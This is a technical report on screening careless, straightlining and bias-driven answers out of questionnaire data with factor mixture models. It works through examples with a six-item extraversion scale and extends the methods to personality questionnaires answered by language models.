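# Screening careless and order-biased answers out of language-model questionnaire data with factor mixture models

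## Careless answers in questionnaires, and why they matter for language models

A factor mixture model is a statistical model that sorts completed questionnaires into groups and explains the answers within each group by one or more unobserved traits. Psychologists use these models to find people who filled in a questionnaire without attending to the items. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, and some of the answers also bear little relation to the items. This report calls each completed questionnaire an answer sheet, whether it comes from a person or a language model, and each answer sheet forms one row of the data.

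### A scale with six items

Personality questionnaires mostly consist of short statements with a fixed set of answers. On a five-point agreement scale, the answers run from 1 ("strongly disagree") through 3 ("neither agree nor disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Psychologists also use the word "scale" for a set of items that target one trait. *A little garbage in, lots of garbage out* (Arias, Garrido and colleagues, 2020) illustrates its screening method with an extraversion scale in which respondents rate how well each of six adjectives describes them (extroverted, bold, talkative, introverted, timid, silent).

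"Extroverted", "bold" and "talkative" are forward-keyed items because agreeing with them indicates high extraversion. "Introverted", "timid" and "silent" are reverse-keyed because agreeing with them indicates low extraversion. Before adding up the answers, the analyst recodes the reverse-keyed items by subtracting each answer from 6. A 1 on "silent" becomes a 5, so a higher number always means more extraversion.

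Analysts treat extraversion as a factor, an unobserved continuous quantity that influences the answers to several items at once. Each item has a loading, which is how strongly and in which direction its answers vary with the factor. If an item has a standardised loading of .70, a person one standard deviation above average in extraversion will tend to answer it .70 standard deviations above its average. Reverse-keyed items have negative loadings in the raw data and positive ones after recoding.

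A one-factor model predicts how strongly items should correlate. If two items share only extraversion, their correlation should equal the product of their standardised loadings, so loadings of .7 and .6 imply a correlation of .42. After recoding, every correlation among the six adjectives should be positive. When the observed correlations differ too much from the predicted ones, the analyst rejects the model, usually assuming that something is wrong with the theory of the trait.

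### What careless answers look like

The problem may instead lie with the respondents. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (Bowling, Huang and DeSimone, 2025) describes people who complete an assessment without following the instructions, reading the questions or giving thoughtful answers. *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) distinguishes carelessness, in which respondents lack the motivation to engage with the task at all, from social desirability, in which they deliberately choose answers that make them look good. Carelessness can also vary within the same person, who may read the opening pages closely and skim the rest.

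Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*, distinguish three forms of careless responding. Straightlining is giving the same answer to every item. A second form is favouring one region of the answer scale regardless of content, for example by mixing 4s and 5s. In random responding, people choose, or try to choose, by chance. Arias and colleagues point out that humans are bad at producing random sequences, and that inattentive answers keep some pattern even when an experimenter has asked for random ones. These forms overlap, and Arias and colleagues count a preference for one side of the scale as a milder kind of straightlining.

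Five invented answer sheets for the six adjectives show the difference. The last column gives the average after recoding.

| Answer sheet | Extroverted | Bold | Talkative | Introverted | Timid | Silent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, outgoing | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4.67 |
| Attentive, reserved | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Straightlining | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.00 |
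| Preference for the upper end | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3.00 |
| Random | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3.33 |

The straightliner would score 3.00, the midpoint, whichever answer they repeated, because the scale has equal numbers of recoded and unrecoded items and the two halves cancel out. Careless people therefore score near the midpoint, which distorts results most when attentive people score far from it. On a twelve-item conscientiousness scale with a midpoint of 36 points, the people Arias and colleagues flagged as careless averaged 38.5, while everyone else averaged 46.8. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the flagged people were somewhat disorganised.

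Kam (2019), in *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure*, explains that random answers weaken the correlations among items, while identical answers strengthen them, even between unrelated items. A sample usually contains both kinds of answers, so the net effect is hard to predict.

How common all this is depends on who is answering and on how one counts. Ertuna and colleagues cite published estimates from 3% to 46%, with 8% to 12% the most usual in research samples. Their own figure fits: of 1,112 Turkish students who filled in a paper questionnaire in class, 126 (11.33%) missed an item that told them to mark "Neutral". Uglanova and colleagues collect rates by setting:

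| Setting | Reported share of careless respondents |
|---|---|
| Offline studies | about 5–12% |
| Large-scale assessments | 6–10% |
| Students answering online | 10–16% |
| Prolific (paid research participants) | 11–32% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk (marketplace for small paid tasks) | 55–80% |

A percentage of careless respondents means little without the rule that produced it, and the figures for Mechanical Turk vary widely with the rule. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, classed only 26% of their Mechanical Turk participants as high-quality respondents, against 68% on Prolific and 53% among students. But their standard also required a plausible completion time and a location that no other participant shared, and barely half of the Mechanical Turk sample met the location requirement. In the same sample, 94% chose "strongly agree" when an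 item instructed them to, compared with 98% on Prolific. When Uglanova and colleagues reanalysed these data with a mixture model, they classed 47.0% of the Mechanical Turk participants as attentive on the extraversion scale, against 88.1% of those on Prolific. Prolific scores higher than Mechanical Turk on each measure, but the gap ranges from about 5 percentage points to more than 40.

### What a few careless people do to the data

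Arias and colleagues tested whether a large sample can absorb a 5% or 10% share of careless respondents, using two groups of American adults from Prolific. The larger group, 725 people, rated 36 adjectives, twelve each for extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. The adjectives came in pairs of opposites, such as "organized" and "disorganized", which never appeared on the same page. The other group, 405 people, answered a six-item optimism questionnaire towards the end of a 150-item session. A factor mixture model then flagged people whose answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items contradicted each other.

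The researchers used two standard measures to judge how well a one-factor model fit the data for each trait. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) grows as the observed correlations get further from those the model implies. Analysts commonly want it below about .08, and preferably nearer .05. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which no items correlate. It should exceed .90, or .95 by a stricter standard.

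| Scale | Flagged | RMSEA, everyone | RMSEA, flagged removed | CFI, everyone | CFI, flagged removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 7.3% | .132 | .077 | .80 | .95 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.7% | .108 | .057 | .84 | .96 |
| Emotional stability | 6.0% | .111 | .059 | .85 | .96 |
| Optimism | 10% | .126 | .054 | .93 | .99 |

The analyst would have to reject all four one-factor models with everyone included, but could accept all four after removing the flagged people. On the conscientiousness scale, this means removing 34 of 725 people.

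A researcher who did not suspect carelessness would probably have fixed the poor fit by adding a separate factor for the reverse-keyed items, and might then have found a meaning for it. Something similar has happened with optimism, where psychologists have argued for decades over whether optimism and pessimism are one trait or two. In the full sample, the factor behind the optimistic items explained 68% of the variance in the factor behind the pessimistic ones, which leaves room for two traits. After 41 people were removed, it explained 96%. A joint analysis of the 36 adjectives showed a similar effect. In the full sample, one of the three factors consisted of reverse-keyed items from all three traits, and another had no clear interpretation. The three intended traits emerged reasonably well after the removal of the 32 people (4.4%) whom the model had flagged on at least two scales.

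Cronbach's alpha, the reliability coefficient that most papers report, would not have revealed the careless answers. It was .88 or .89 on all four scales before cleaning and rose by no more than .03 afterward.

This result is partly circular. The mixture model flags answer sheets that contradict a one-factor pattern, so a one-factor model is bound to fit better once they are removed. But the result is more than an artefact. In the larger sample, 40% to 53% of the flagged people also missed a separate attention item that the model did not use, compared with fewer than 3% of the rest. Kam reached a similar conclusion without a mixture model. He used five instructed items to identify careless respondents among 436 students in Shanghai, who described both themselves and a roommate. One of the six factors of a well-known personality inventory failed to appear in this sample, and Kam attributes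 such distortion to the careless respondents.

### The older screening indices

Psychologists used indices to find careless respondents long before they used mixture models, and the indices are still more familiar. *Procedures for Computing Indices of Careless Responding* (Yentes and Wilhelm, 2023) documents free software for computing most of them.

The simplest index is the long-string index, the length of the longest run of identical answers. Twenty consecutive answers of "strongly disagree" are suspicious, particularly if the items include both positively and negatively keyed ones, but a single "disagree" in the middle cuts the run in half. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an answer sheet lies from the centre of all the answer sheets, taking the correlations among items into account. Arias and colleagues object that it detects unusual answers, which an attentive person can also give.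 Even-odd consistency splits each scale into its even- and odd-numbered items, averages each half, and correlates the two sets of averages within one person across all the scales. A low correlation suggests random answers. This index needs several scales, so it cannot be computed for the six adjectives alone.

Attention checks differ in that the researcher has to add them to the questionnaire beforehand. Some are statements that nobody could truthfully endorse, such as a claim to work fourteen months a year, and others are instructions to pick a particular answer. Bowling and colleagues advise spreading several throughout the questionnaire.

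Each of these indices yields a number, so researchers must choose a cut-off for flagging respondents. The Mahalanobis distance function in Yentes and Wilhelm's software flags outliers at a 99% confidence level by default. Bowling and colleagues recommend setting the cut-off before the analysis and tailoring it to each study, ideally through a pilot in which some participants are asked to answer carelessly. Few studies have the resources for such a pilot. Uglanova and colleagues know of no clear theoretical or statistical rule for setting thresholds, and they cite several studies in which small changes to a threshold substantially changed the share of respondents flagged.

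Even a well-chosen cut-off does not show what the index has measured. Someone who agrees with both "outgoing" and "shy" may have been careless, but Kam notes that they may also be ambivalent or tend to agree with statements in general. Many researchers never face this ambiguity because they do not check data quality. *Practices in Data-Quality Evaluation* reviewed 3,298 psychology articles from 2022 that used online questionnaires and found that 55% used no check and another 24% used only one.

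A mixture model replaces the raw index with a posterior class probability, which is the probability that an answer sheet belongs to the careless class, given the answers and the fitted model. If the model is right, this probability measures how certain the classification is, which a raw index such as a run of eleven equal answers does not. The analyst must still choose a cutoff. Arias and colleagues flagged everyone above 50% and mention 75% as a more cautious alternative.

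### The same questionnaires, given to language models

Giving a questionnaire to a language model takes little more than pasting it into a prompt. In *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a framework for psychological tests of language models, the model is instructed to answer each statement in a 44-item personality inventory with the number of the option that shows how far it agrees. The first statement is "I see myself as someone who is talkative." In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-item inventory in the same wording that people receive. They presented each item in a fresh context, so the model could not see the other items or its earlier answers. For the open-source models, they restricted the output to valid answers; for the commercial ones, they used a text pattern to find the answer in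 the reply. Each model's 300 answers formed one answer sheet. Other researchers obtain many answer sheets from a single model by telling it to answer as various personas or by running it repeatedly.

Meyer and colleagues name three uses for language models' questionnaire scores: describing how a model will behave towards its users, assessing its propensity for risky or harmful choices, and letting models stand in for human participants in research. For any of these uses, an answer that ignores the item is as harmful as it is in a survey of people. For example, a model that answers 4 to every item on a risk-taking scale would score 4.0 and look bold if all the items were forward-keyed, but would score 3.0 and look moderate if the scale were balanced, even though its answers have nothing to do with risk.

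Five of the 56 models gave the same number for every item of the inventory. Their answer sheets are indistinguishable from those of human straightliners, so any index that detects human straightliners will also detect these models.

The causes can hardly be the same, though. A person who straightlines has stopped reading and repeats the previous answer down the page. These models received the wording of each item separately, so they had no previous answer to repeat, and boredom or fatigue over a long questionnaire cannot explain the pattern. Chance cannot explain it either, because Meyer and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, which removes random variation from the choice of words. The pattern only requires the answer to depend more on the format, such as the number, letter or position of an option, than on the content. Applied to a language model, "careless" can therefore only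 describe this pattern of answers, without implying anything about attention or effort.

The difference matters for screening because the tools developed for people rely on assumptions about inattentive humans. Completion time can show whether a person could have read the page, but it provides no comparable evidence about a model. An instructed item may be no better, since a model trained to follow instructions could well pick the answer it is told to pick and still ignore the content of ordinary items. Arias and colleagues also build into their mixture model the expectation that most respondents answer thoughtfully. That expectation is already doubtful on Mechanical Turk, and it is unjustified as a starting point for language models, because most of them may be biased to some degree.

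## How a factor mixture model separates two kinds of answer sheet

A factor mixture model combines latent class analysis, which sorts people into unobserved groups, with the factor model, which explains why answers to different items are correlated. Lubke and Muthén, in *Investigating Population Heterogeneity With Factor Mixture Models* (2005), describe the first as clustering participants and the second as clustering items. Screening for careless answers requires both, because attentive and careless people form separate groups and the members of each group still differ from one another.

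### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis assumes that a sample contains several classes of people, but that the data don't record who belongs to which. Each class has its own average answer to each item. The model treats answers to different items as unrelated within a class, so any correlation in the whole sample must come from differences between classes. Lubke and Muthén give the example of a mathematics test on which only some children have mastered the necessary skill. Children who solve one item tend to solve the next because they probably have the skill.

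Suppose that, after recoding, half the respondents average 4 on each of the six adjectives and the other half average 2, with a variance of 1 within each half. Across the whole sample, any two items have a covariance of .5 × .5 × (4 − 2)² = 1. Each item has a total variance of 2, so the correlation between any two items is .5, although the items are unrelated within each half.

This is a poor description of extraversion, which varies by degree. A latent class analysis would have to split the attentive respondents into classes, such as very outgoing and fairly outgoing, and treat everyone within each class as identical apart from noise. Arias and colleagues make the same point about a psychological disorder. People either have it or do not, but those who have it also differ in severity.

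### The factor model

The factor model handles differences of degree. It describes person i's answer to item j as

yᵢⱼ = νⱼ + λⱼηᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here ηᵢ is the person's position on the factor and λⱼ is the item's loading. The intercept νⱼ is the expected answer from someone whose factor score is zero, and the residual eᵢⱼ is the part of the answer that the factor does not explain, including measurement error. If the factor has variance φ, the covariance of two items is the product of their loadings times φ.

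With all loadings, the factor variance and the residual variances set to 1, every covariance is 1, every item variance is 2 and every correlation is .5. These are the same correlations as in the two-class example, so an analyst could not identify which model had produced the data from a correlation table, but could from the total scores. In the two-class example, totals on the six recoded items cluster around 12 and 24, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 within each cluster. In the factor model, they form a single bell curve around 18 with a standard deviation of about 6.5.

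The factor model has the opposite weakness to latent class analysis because it applies the same intercepts and loadings to everybody. It assumes the same equation for a person who reads "silent" and a person who does not.

### The combination

A factor mixture model gives each class its own factor model. With two classes, the density of an answer sheet y (roughly, how probable that pattern of answers is) is a weighted average:

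f(y) = π × f_careless(y) + (1 − π) × f_attentive(y)

The weight π is the share of careless answer sheets in the sample. In the linear version of the model, each class's density is multivariate normal, with means and covariances determined by that class's intercepts, loadings and variances. Lubke and Muthén point out that the model reduces to the older factor model when there is only one class, and to latent class analysis when the factor variance is zero in every class.

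Once the software has estimated all these quantities, Bayes' rule gives the posterior class probability:

P(careless | y) = π × f_careless(y) / [π × f_careless(y) + (1 − π) × f_attentive(y)]

If 10% of the sheets are careless and a certain answer pattern is 20 times as probable in the careless class as in the attentive one, a sheet with that pattern has a probability of 2 / (2 + 0.9), or .69, of being careless. The estimation needs no known examples of careless respondents, because it searches for the share of careless sheets, intercepts, loadings and variances that make the whole data set most probable.

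Without further restrictions, though, the model may find any two groups. The best-fitting division might be between native and non-native speakers, or between two age groups with different ideas of what "bold" means. The model also assumes that answers are normally distributed within each class. Lubke and Muthén warn that departures from normality can affect the number of classes an analysis appears to find, and answers on a five-point scale are never exactly normal. An extra class may therefore only compensate for a lopsided distribution.

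Researchers looking for careless respondents therefore fix some of the parameters in advance, based on a theory of what careless answers look like. García-Batista, Guerra-Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Using Constrained Factor Mixture Analysis to Validate Mixed-Worded Psychological Scales*, call this approach constrained factor mixture analysis. The models below differ mainly in these constraints.

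### The 2020 specification

The model that Arias and colleagues published in 2020, which produced the before-and-after figures in the previous section, relies entirely on reverse-keyed items. After recoding, the two halves of the scale agree for attentive people but disagree for someone who gives a 5 to both "bold" and "timid". Among careless people, forward-keyed and recoded reverse-keyed items should therefore correlate negatively.

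The researchers translate this into loadings. After recoding, all items load +1 in the attentive class. In the careless class, forward-keyed items load +1 and reverse-keyed items load −1. Intercepts and residuals are the same in both classes, and both factor means are zero. Apart from the loadings, only the factor variance may differ between the classes.

The factor represents extraversion in the attentive class, but in the careless class it represents how strongly a person prefers one end of the scale, and which end. Arias and colleagues label it "whatever" in the careless class because they expect it to be an inseparable mixture of response styles. A mean of zero implies that people in the careless class lean towards the top of the scale about as often as towards the bottom.

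### The six adjectives worked through

Suppose both factor variances and all residual variances are 1, all intercepts are 3 (the midpoint) and 10% of the answer sheets are careless. For each sheet, we recode the three reverse-keyed answers, subtract 3 from all six and compute two sums. S₁ adds all six numbers, which weights them by the attentive loadings. S₂ adds the three forward-keyed numbers and subtracts the three reverse-keyed ones, which weights them by the careless loadings.

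The log density of a sheet in either class is a constant minus half of (the sum of the six squared numbers − S²/7), where S is that class's own sum. The 7 is the residual variance plus six times the factor variance. The constant and the sum of squares are the same in both classes, so they cancel, leaving

ln f_attentive(y) − ln f_careless(y) = (S₁² − S₂²) / 14

If someone answers 5 to everything, the centred and recoded answers are 2, 2, 2, −2, −2, −2. S₁ is 0 and S₂ is 12, so the log ratio is −144/14, or about −10.3. The pattern is roughly 29,000 times as probable in the careless class, which raises the probability that the sheet is careless from .10 to .9997. The table gives the result for this sheet and six others, four of which come from the previous section or are close variants of sheets there.

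| Answer sheet | Raw answers, forward-keyed items first | S₁ | S₂ | Careless probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5s | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 12 | .9997 |
| Preference for the upper end | 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 4 | 0 | 8 | .91 |
| All 4s | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 6 | .59 |
| All 3s | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | .10 |
| Random | 4, 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 | 1 | 1 | .10 |
| Attentive, reserved | 2, 2, 1, 4, 4, 5 | −8 | 0 | .001 |
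| Attentive, outgoing | 5, 4, 5, 1, 2, 1 | 10 | 0 | .0001 |

The sheet that mixes 4s and 5s gets a higher careless probability than the unbroken row of 4s, whereas a long-string index would rank them the other way round. In this model, the careless probability depends only on how far the answers lean to one side regardless of keying, not on repetition. The row of 4s is flagged at a cutoff of 50% but not at 75%. Its pattern is 13 times as probable in the careless class, but careless sheets are rare enough in this example that its classification remains uncertain.

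This version of the model misses the row of 3s and the random row, which both stay at their starting value of .10. This happens because the log ratio depends only on F, the sum of the three forward-keyed numbers, and R, the sum of the three recoded reverse-keyed ones. Since S₁ = F + R and S₂ = F − R, the log ratio simplifies to 2FR/7. The evidence points towards carelessness when the two halves of the scale fall on opposite sides of the midpoint and towards attention when they fall on the same side. If either half averages out to the midpoint, there is no evidence either way. Random answers are as likely to put the two halves on the same side as on opposite sides. Of the 15,625 possible answer sheets for six five-point items, this example flags 1,400 at the 50% cutoff, so someone who picks every answer with equal probability has a 9% chance of being flagged.

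These ties are exact only when the two factor variances are equal. With real data, the software estimates the variances separately, which moves the starting point a little. If the careless class had no factor variance at all, the row of 3s would rise to .23, still far below the cutoff. Arias and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the model to be most effective against straightlining and that random and middle responding call for other methods.

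The model does flag some random-looking sheets, provided that they also lean to one side. Arias and colleagues print four of the conscientiousness sheets that their model flagged. One is an extreme case of straightlining, with a careless probability of 1. Another, at .90, uses every point of the answer scale but favours one side, and the respondent claims to be very responsible and organised but hardly conscientious. The other two, at .70 and .52, contain contradictory answers to about half of the pairs of opposites, which the researchers think could reflect wandering attention.

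The method needs reverse-keyed items. If all six adjectives were forward-keyed, S₁ and S₂ would be the same sum, and the formula could not separate the two classes for any answer sheet.

### Trait against bias

Meyer and colleagues start from a different model and arrive at the same two sums. They describe an answer as

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where m is the midpoint of the answer scale and kⱼ is +1 for forward-keyed and −1 for reverse-keyed items. θᵢ is the respondent's trait level, bᵢ is the response bias and εᵢⱼ is noise. The answers stay as given, without recoding. The trait pushes the answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. On average, then, a respondent's forward-keyed answers equal θ + b and the reverse-keyed answers equal 2m − θ + b. Solving for the two unknowns gives an estimate of each:

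trait estimate = m + ½ × (forward mean − reverse mean)

bias estimate = ½ × (forward mean + reverse mean) − m

The person who answers 5 throughout has forward and reverse means of 5. The trait estimate is 3, the midpoint, and the bias estimate is 2, the highest possible. The outgoing person in the table has a forward mean of 4.67 and a reverse mean of 1.33, which give a trait estimate of 4.67 and a bias estimate of 0.

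For the six adjectives, S₁ is six times the trait estimate measured from the midpoint, and S₂ is six times the bias estimate, so the log ratio is 18/7 times (squared trait − squared bias). In this example, the 2020 model flags a sheet when its squared bias exceeds its squared trait by more than about .85. If half the sheets were careless instead of a tenth, the model would flag every sheet whose bias was larger in magnitude than its trait, however small both were.

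The comparison can miss a biased answer sheet that also shows a strong trait. Someone who gives 5s to "extroverted", "bold" and "talkative" and 3s to their three opposites has a trait estimate one point above the midpoint and a bias of one point. The two cancel, so the careless probability stays at .10, even though the person who answered 4 to everything had the same bias and was flagged.

In the model of Meyer and colleagues, this mixed case is normal because every respondent has both a trait and a bias. The mixture model can be seen as a stricter version, in which the attentive class has no bias and the careless class has no trait. García-Batista and colleagues defend the stricter view for human respondents. They object to models that assign everyone some bias, because mixture-model studies have traced most of the contradiction between answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items to between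 4% and 20% of respondents.

The trait and bias estimates can also describe a whole sample without sorting anyone. Meyer and colleagues correlate respondents' forward means with their reverse means, again without recoding. The correlation is −1 if respondents differ only in the trait, because a high forward mean then goes with a low reverse mean, and +1 if they differ only in bias. Ignoring noise, the share of the differences due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation. A correlation of −.8 therefore corresponds to a bias share of 10%, and a correlation of +.6 to 80%. Meyer and colleagues found low bias shares among people and high ones among language models.

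### What later models assume about the careless class

Several other models keep the two classes but describe the careless one differently. Steinmann, Strietholt and Braeken developed theirs for school surveys, in *A Constrained Factor Mixture Analysis Model for Consistent and Inconsistent Respondents* (2021). Kam and Cheung published *A Constrained Factor Mixture Model for Detecting Careless Responses* in 2023. In the same year, Arias, Ponce and colleagues extended their group's 2020 approach from straightlining to other response styles, in *Detecting non-content-based response styles in survey data*. Cao, Finos and colleagues leave the structure of the careless class open in *A novel CFA + EFA model to detect aberrant respondents* (2024). The mixture IRT model of Uglanova and colleagues is the most recent.

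| Model | Answers treated as | Assumptions about the careless class |
|---|---|---|
| Arias and colleagues, 2020 | Continuous, recoded | Reverse-keyed items load −1; intercepts are the same as in the attentive class |
| Steinmann and colleagues | Continuous, recoded | Reverse-keyed loadings keep their size but change sign; their intercepts and the factor mean are free |
| Kam and Cheung | Continuous | The signs of the loadings separate the classes; the class should hold both repeated and random answers |
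| Arias and colleagues, 2023 | Continuous, not recoded | All items share one loading and one intercept |
| Cao and colleagues | Continuous | Any pattern of loadings; the analyst chooses only the number of factors |
| Uglanova and colleagues | Ordered categories, not recoded | All items share one set of thresholds; respondents may prefer high or low options |

#### Freeing the intercepts

The worked example used intercepts of 3 for simplicity, but on many scales the average answer of attentive people is not the midpoint. On the conscientiousness scale in the previous section, for example, the unflagged respondents averaged 3.9 per item. Because the 2020 model uses the same intercepts for both classes, it measures everyone's deviation from that average rather than from the midpoint.

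If the recoded intercepts of the six adjectives were 4 and everything else stayed the same, a person who answered 4 to everything would match the average exactly on the three forward-keyed items. F would then be zero, and the careless probability would fall from .59 to .10. For the row of 3s, the probability would fall to .008, because that row resembles the answers of an attentive person who is rather less outgoing than most. Only the row of 5s would still have a high careless probability, at .996.

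Steinmann and colleagues' model avoids part of this problem. As García-Batista and colleagues describe it, the two classes answer forward-keyed items in the same way, but each class has its own intercepts for the reverse-keyed items. The careless class can then centre on a raw answer of 4 for every item, that is, 4 on the forward-keyed adjectives and 2 on the recoded reverse-keyed ones. In the example, this raises the row of 4s from .10 to .77, but the row of 3s returns only to .10. The factor mean of the careless class is also free, so the class as a whole can lean towards agreement or disagreement.

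Steinmann and colleagues call their classes "consistent" and "inconsistent", which is more cautious than "attentive" and "careless". They fitted the model to five data sets of children and adolescents from Germany, Australia and the United States and placed between 7% and 20% of respondents in the inconsistent class. Those respondents tended to be weaker readers and to score lower on reasoning tests. A child who misreads a negatively worded item may be trying hard, and researchers cannot tell this child from an inattentive one by the answers alone.

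A model with fewer constraints does not necessarily screen better. García-Batista and colleagues applied both models to 632 people in the Dominican Republic who completed the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, which has five positively and five negatively worded items. Both models flagged about 8% of the sample. Removing the people flagged by the 2020 model eliminated most of the contradiction between answers to the positive and negative items, while removing those flagged by the model of Steinmann and colleagues eliminated only part of it. This is a single data set, and the criterion favours a model built to find that contradiction. The result still shows that two reasonable sets of constraints can flag similar numbers of people but have different effects on the cleaned data.

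#### Making all items alike

Kam and Cheung argue that earlier constrained models make statistical assumptions too restrictive to identify every type of careless respondent. They designed their own model to catch people who answer at random as well as people who give long strings of the same answer. On data from 1,455 real respondents and on simulated data, they report that it fit better than two earlier models and agreed more closely with other signs of carelessness.

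The 2023 model from Arias and colleagues has a similar aim. Among attentive readers, an item's intercept depends on how strong the statement is, since fewer people will agree that they are the life of every party than that they enjoy company. Its loading depends on how well the statement distinguishes people who are high on the trait from people who are low. If a person ignores what the items mean, the items become interchangeable. The careless class should therefore have one intercept and one loading shared by all items, while the attentive class has separate values for each item. The researchers leave the reverse-keyed answers as given, because recoding would make identical answers look different.

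This gives the model a second source of evidence, which is whether a sheet follows the usual ups and downs between items. Suppose attentive people average 4 on "extroverted", 3 on "bold" and 2 on "talkative", and 2 on "introverted", 3 on "timid" and 4 on "silent". Suppose also that the careless class has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 1 for every item, and that the variances and the 10% share are unchanged. The row of 3s now gets a careless probability of .45 instead of .10, because it lacks the differences between items that attentive answers should show. The random row 4, 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 also rises to .45. Both are just below the cutoff, but with another six items of the same kind, answered in the same way, both would reach .86.

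The class has to cover people who agree with everything, disagree with everything, stay in the middle, or answer at random or in a regular pattern. Arias and colleagues accept that these are separate styles with no single continuous quantity behind them. They call the factor in this class a mathematical artefact of mixing the styles. Researchers can learn little about a person from their score on this factor, which is in the model only to make the class broad enough.

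#### Treating answers as categories

All the models so far treat the numbers 1 to 5 as points on a continuous scale with normally distributed residuals. Uglanova and colleagues consider this a limitation because linear models cannot represent classes whose answers have differently shaped distributions. Attentive answers to an item often cluster around one option, whereas random answers are spread evenly over all five.

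A mixture IRT model works with the probability of each option instead. Five options have four boundaries between them. In the attentive class, the probability that person i's answer to item j lies above boundary k is

P(above k | attentive) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(αⱼθᵢ + βⱼₖ)])

The discrimination αⱼ acts as a loading and is negative for reverse-keyed items because the answers are not recoded. The threshold βⱼₖ sets how easily people cross boundary k on item j. The trait θᵢ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If a questionnaire measures several traits, the product αⱼθᵢ is replaced by a sum of products, one for each trait.

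In the careless class, the equation loses everything that depends on the item:

P(above k | careless) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(ζᵢ + βₖ)])

The thresholds no longer have an item subscript, so they are the same for "timid" and "bold". ζᵢ is the respondent's preference for higher or lower options. Its variance, which is estimated from the data, determines what kind of carelessness the class describes. If the variance is zero and the thresholds are spaced to make all five options equally likely, the equation describes pure random responding. If the variance is very large, most people give the same answer to every item. Intermediate variances describe preferences for a region of the scale. Uglanova and colleagues simulate such a preference with the thresholds 5, 3, 1 and −1, under which a person with ζ = 0 chooses 4 about 46% of the time and 5 about 27%.

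Modelling the careless class as pure random responding helps with only one of the two sheets that the 2020 model missed. This example assumes discriminations of 2 for the forward-keyed adjectives and −2 for the reverse-keyed ones, thresholds of 3, 1, −1 and −3 for all six, and a careless share of 10% as before. Each possible sheet then has a probability of 1/15,625 in the careless class. The random row is about twelve times less probable in the attentive class, so its careless probability rises to .57. The careless probability of the row of 3s drops to .002, because an attentive person near the average produces that row far more often than a random process does.

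The result reverses if the careless class consists of straightliners. With a variance of 1,000 for ζ and thresholds that make each option equally popular across the class, the row of 3s has a probability of about .84 of belonging to the careless class. The random row's probability is practically zero, because a straightliner would almost never produce such a row.

Uglanova and colleagues describe the careless class as a "catch-all" for different patterns and warn against interpreting its parameters. When a sample contains both straightliners and random responders, the model fits a single variance to both, so how it classifies a given sheet depends partly on the other sheets in the sample. They mention an alternative by Jin and colleagues, who give each type of careless responding its own class, but this requires the researcher to decide beforehand which types exist. Other extensions classify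 each answer separately, so that a respondent can start attentively and become careless later, but they make the model more complicated.

#### Leaving the structure free

Cao and colleagues remove the most assumptions. They object that earlier models make the aberrant class a slightly altered copy of the attentive one, for example by reversing some signs, which works only if the questionnaire includes reverse-keyed items or outside information about the respondents is available. Their attentive class is a confirmatory factor model, in which the researcher specifies which items belong to which trait and fixes the other loadings at zero. The aberrant class is an exploratory factor model with no loadings fixed at zero. It should capture respondents who do not fit the intended structure, whatever the reason.

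The analyst still has to choose the number of factors in the second class. For careless responding, Cao and colleagues recommend comparing several numbers, because careless answers can strengthen some correlations and weaken others. For faking, such as job applicants presenting themselves as ideal employees, they found one factor is enough. Fakers pay close attention to the items, so a model that could detect only answers that ignore the content would miss them.

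This generality makes the model harder to estimate and its results harder to interpret. With six items and one factor in each class, the model of Cao and colleagues has 27 free parameters, compared with 15 for the 2020 model if no residuals correlate. A small careless class may contain too few people to estimate its share of those parameters. The 2020 model can detect only one kind of contradiction, so a flagged sheet has a definite pattern. A class with no prescribed structure may include straightliners and fakers, but it may equally include people who read every item carefully and for whom being talkative is unrelated to being bold.

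## How language models' answers depart from item content

The mixture models above define careless answers by human habits: repeating one answer, favouring one end of the scale or choosing at random. Language models produce all of these patterns. Their answers also change with features of the questionnaire that make little difference to people, such as whether the options are labelled with numbers or letters.

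### Constant answers

The five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items in Meyer and colleagues' study resemble human straightliners. All five are open models, which researchers can download and run themselves. Four are small by current standards, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the fifth has 30 billion.

Small models showed this tendency in earlier tests too. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey. Models with a few billion parameters or fewer nearly always chose the same option, usually the one labelled "A". Current larger models rarely go this far. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 recent models 300 items about their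 own behaviour, 30 times each, with random variation switched on. No model gave the same answer to any item in all 30 runs.

A person who straightlines one questionnaire, giving the same answer to every item, may answer the next one carefully. A language model's constant answer depends on both the model and the format, so it returns whenever a researcher repeats the prompt without random variation, but it may disappear when the format changes. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a case for two models with 7 and 12 billion parameters. For some option orders, but not others, their results did not vary across 13 three-option opinion questions, which suggests that those orders fixed the answer largely regardless of the question.

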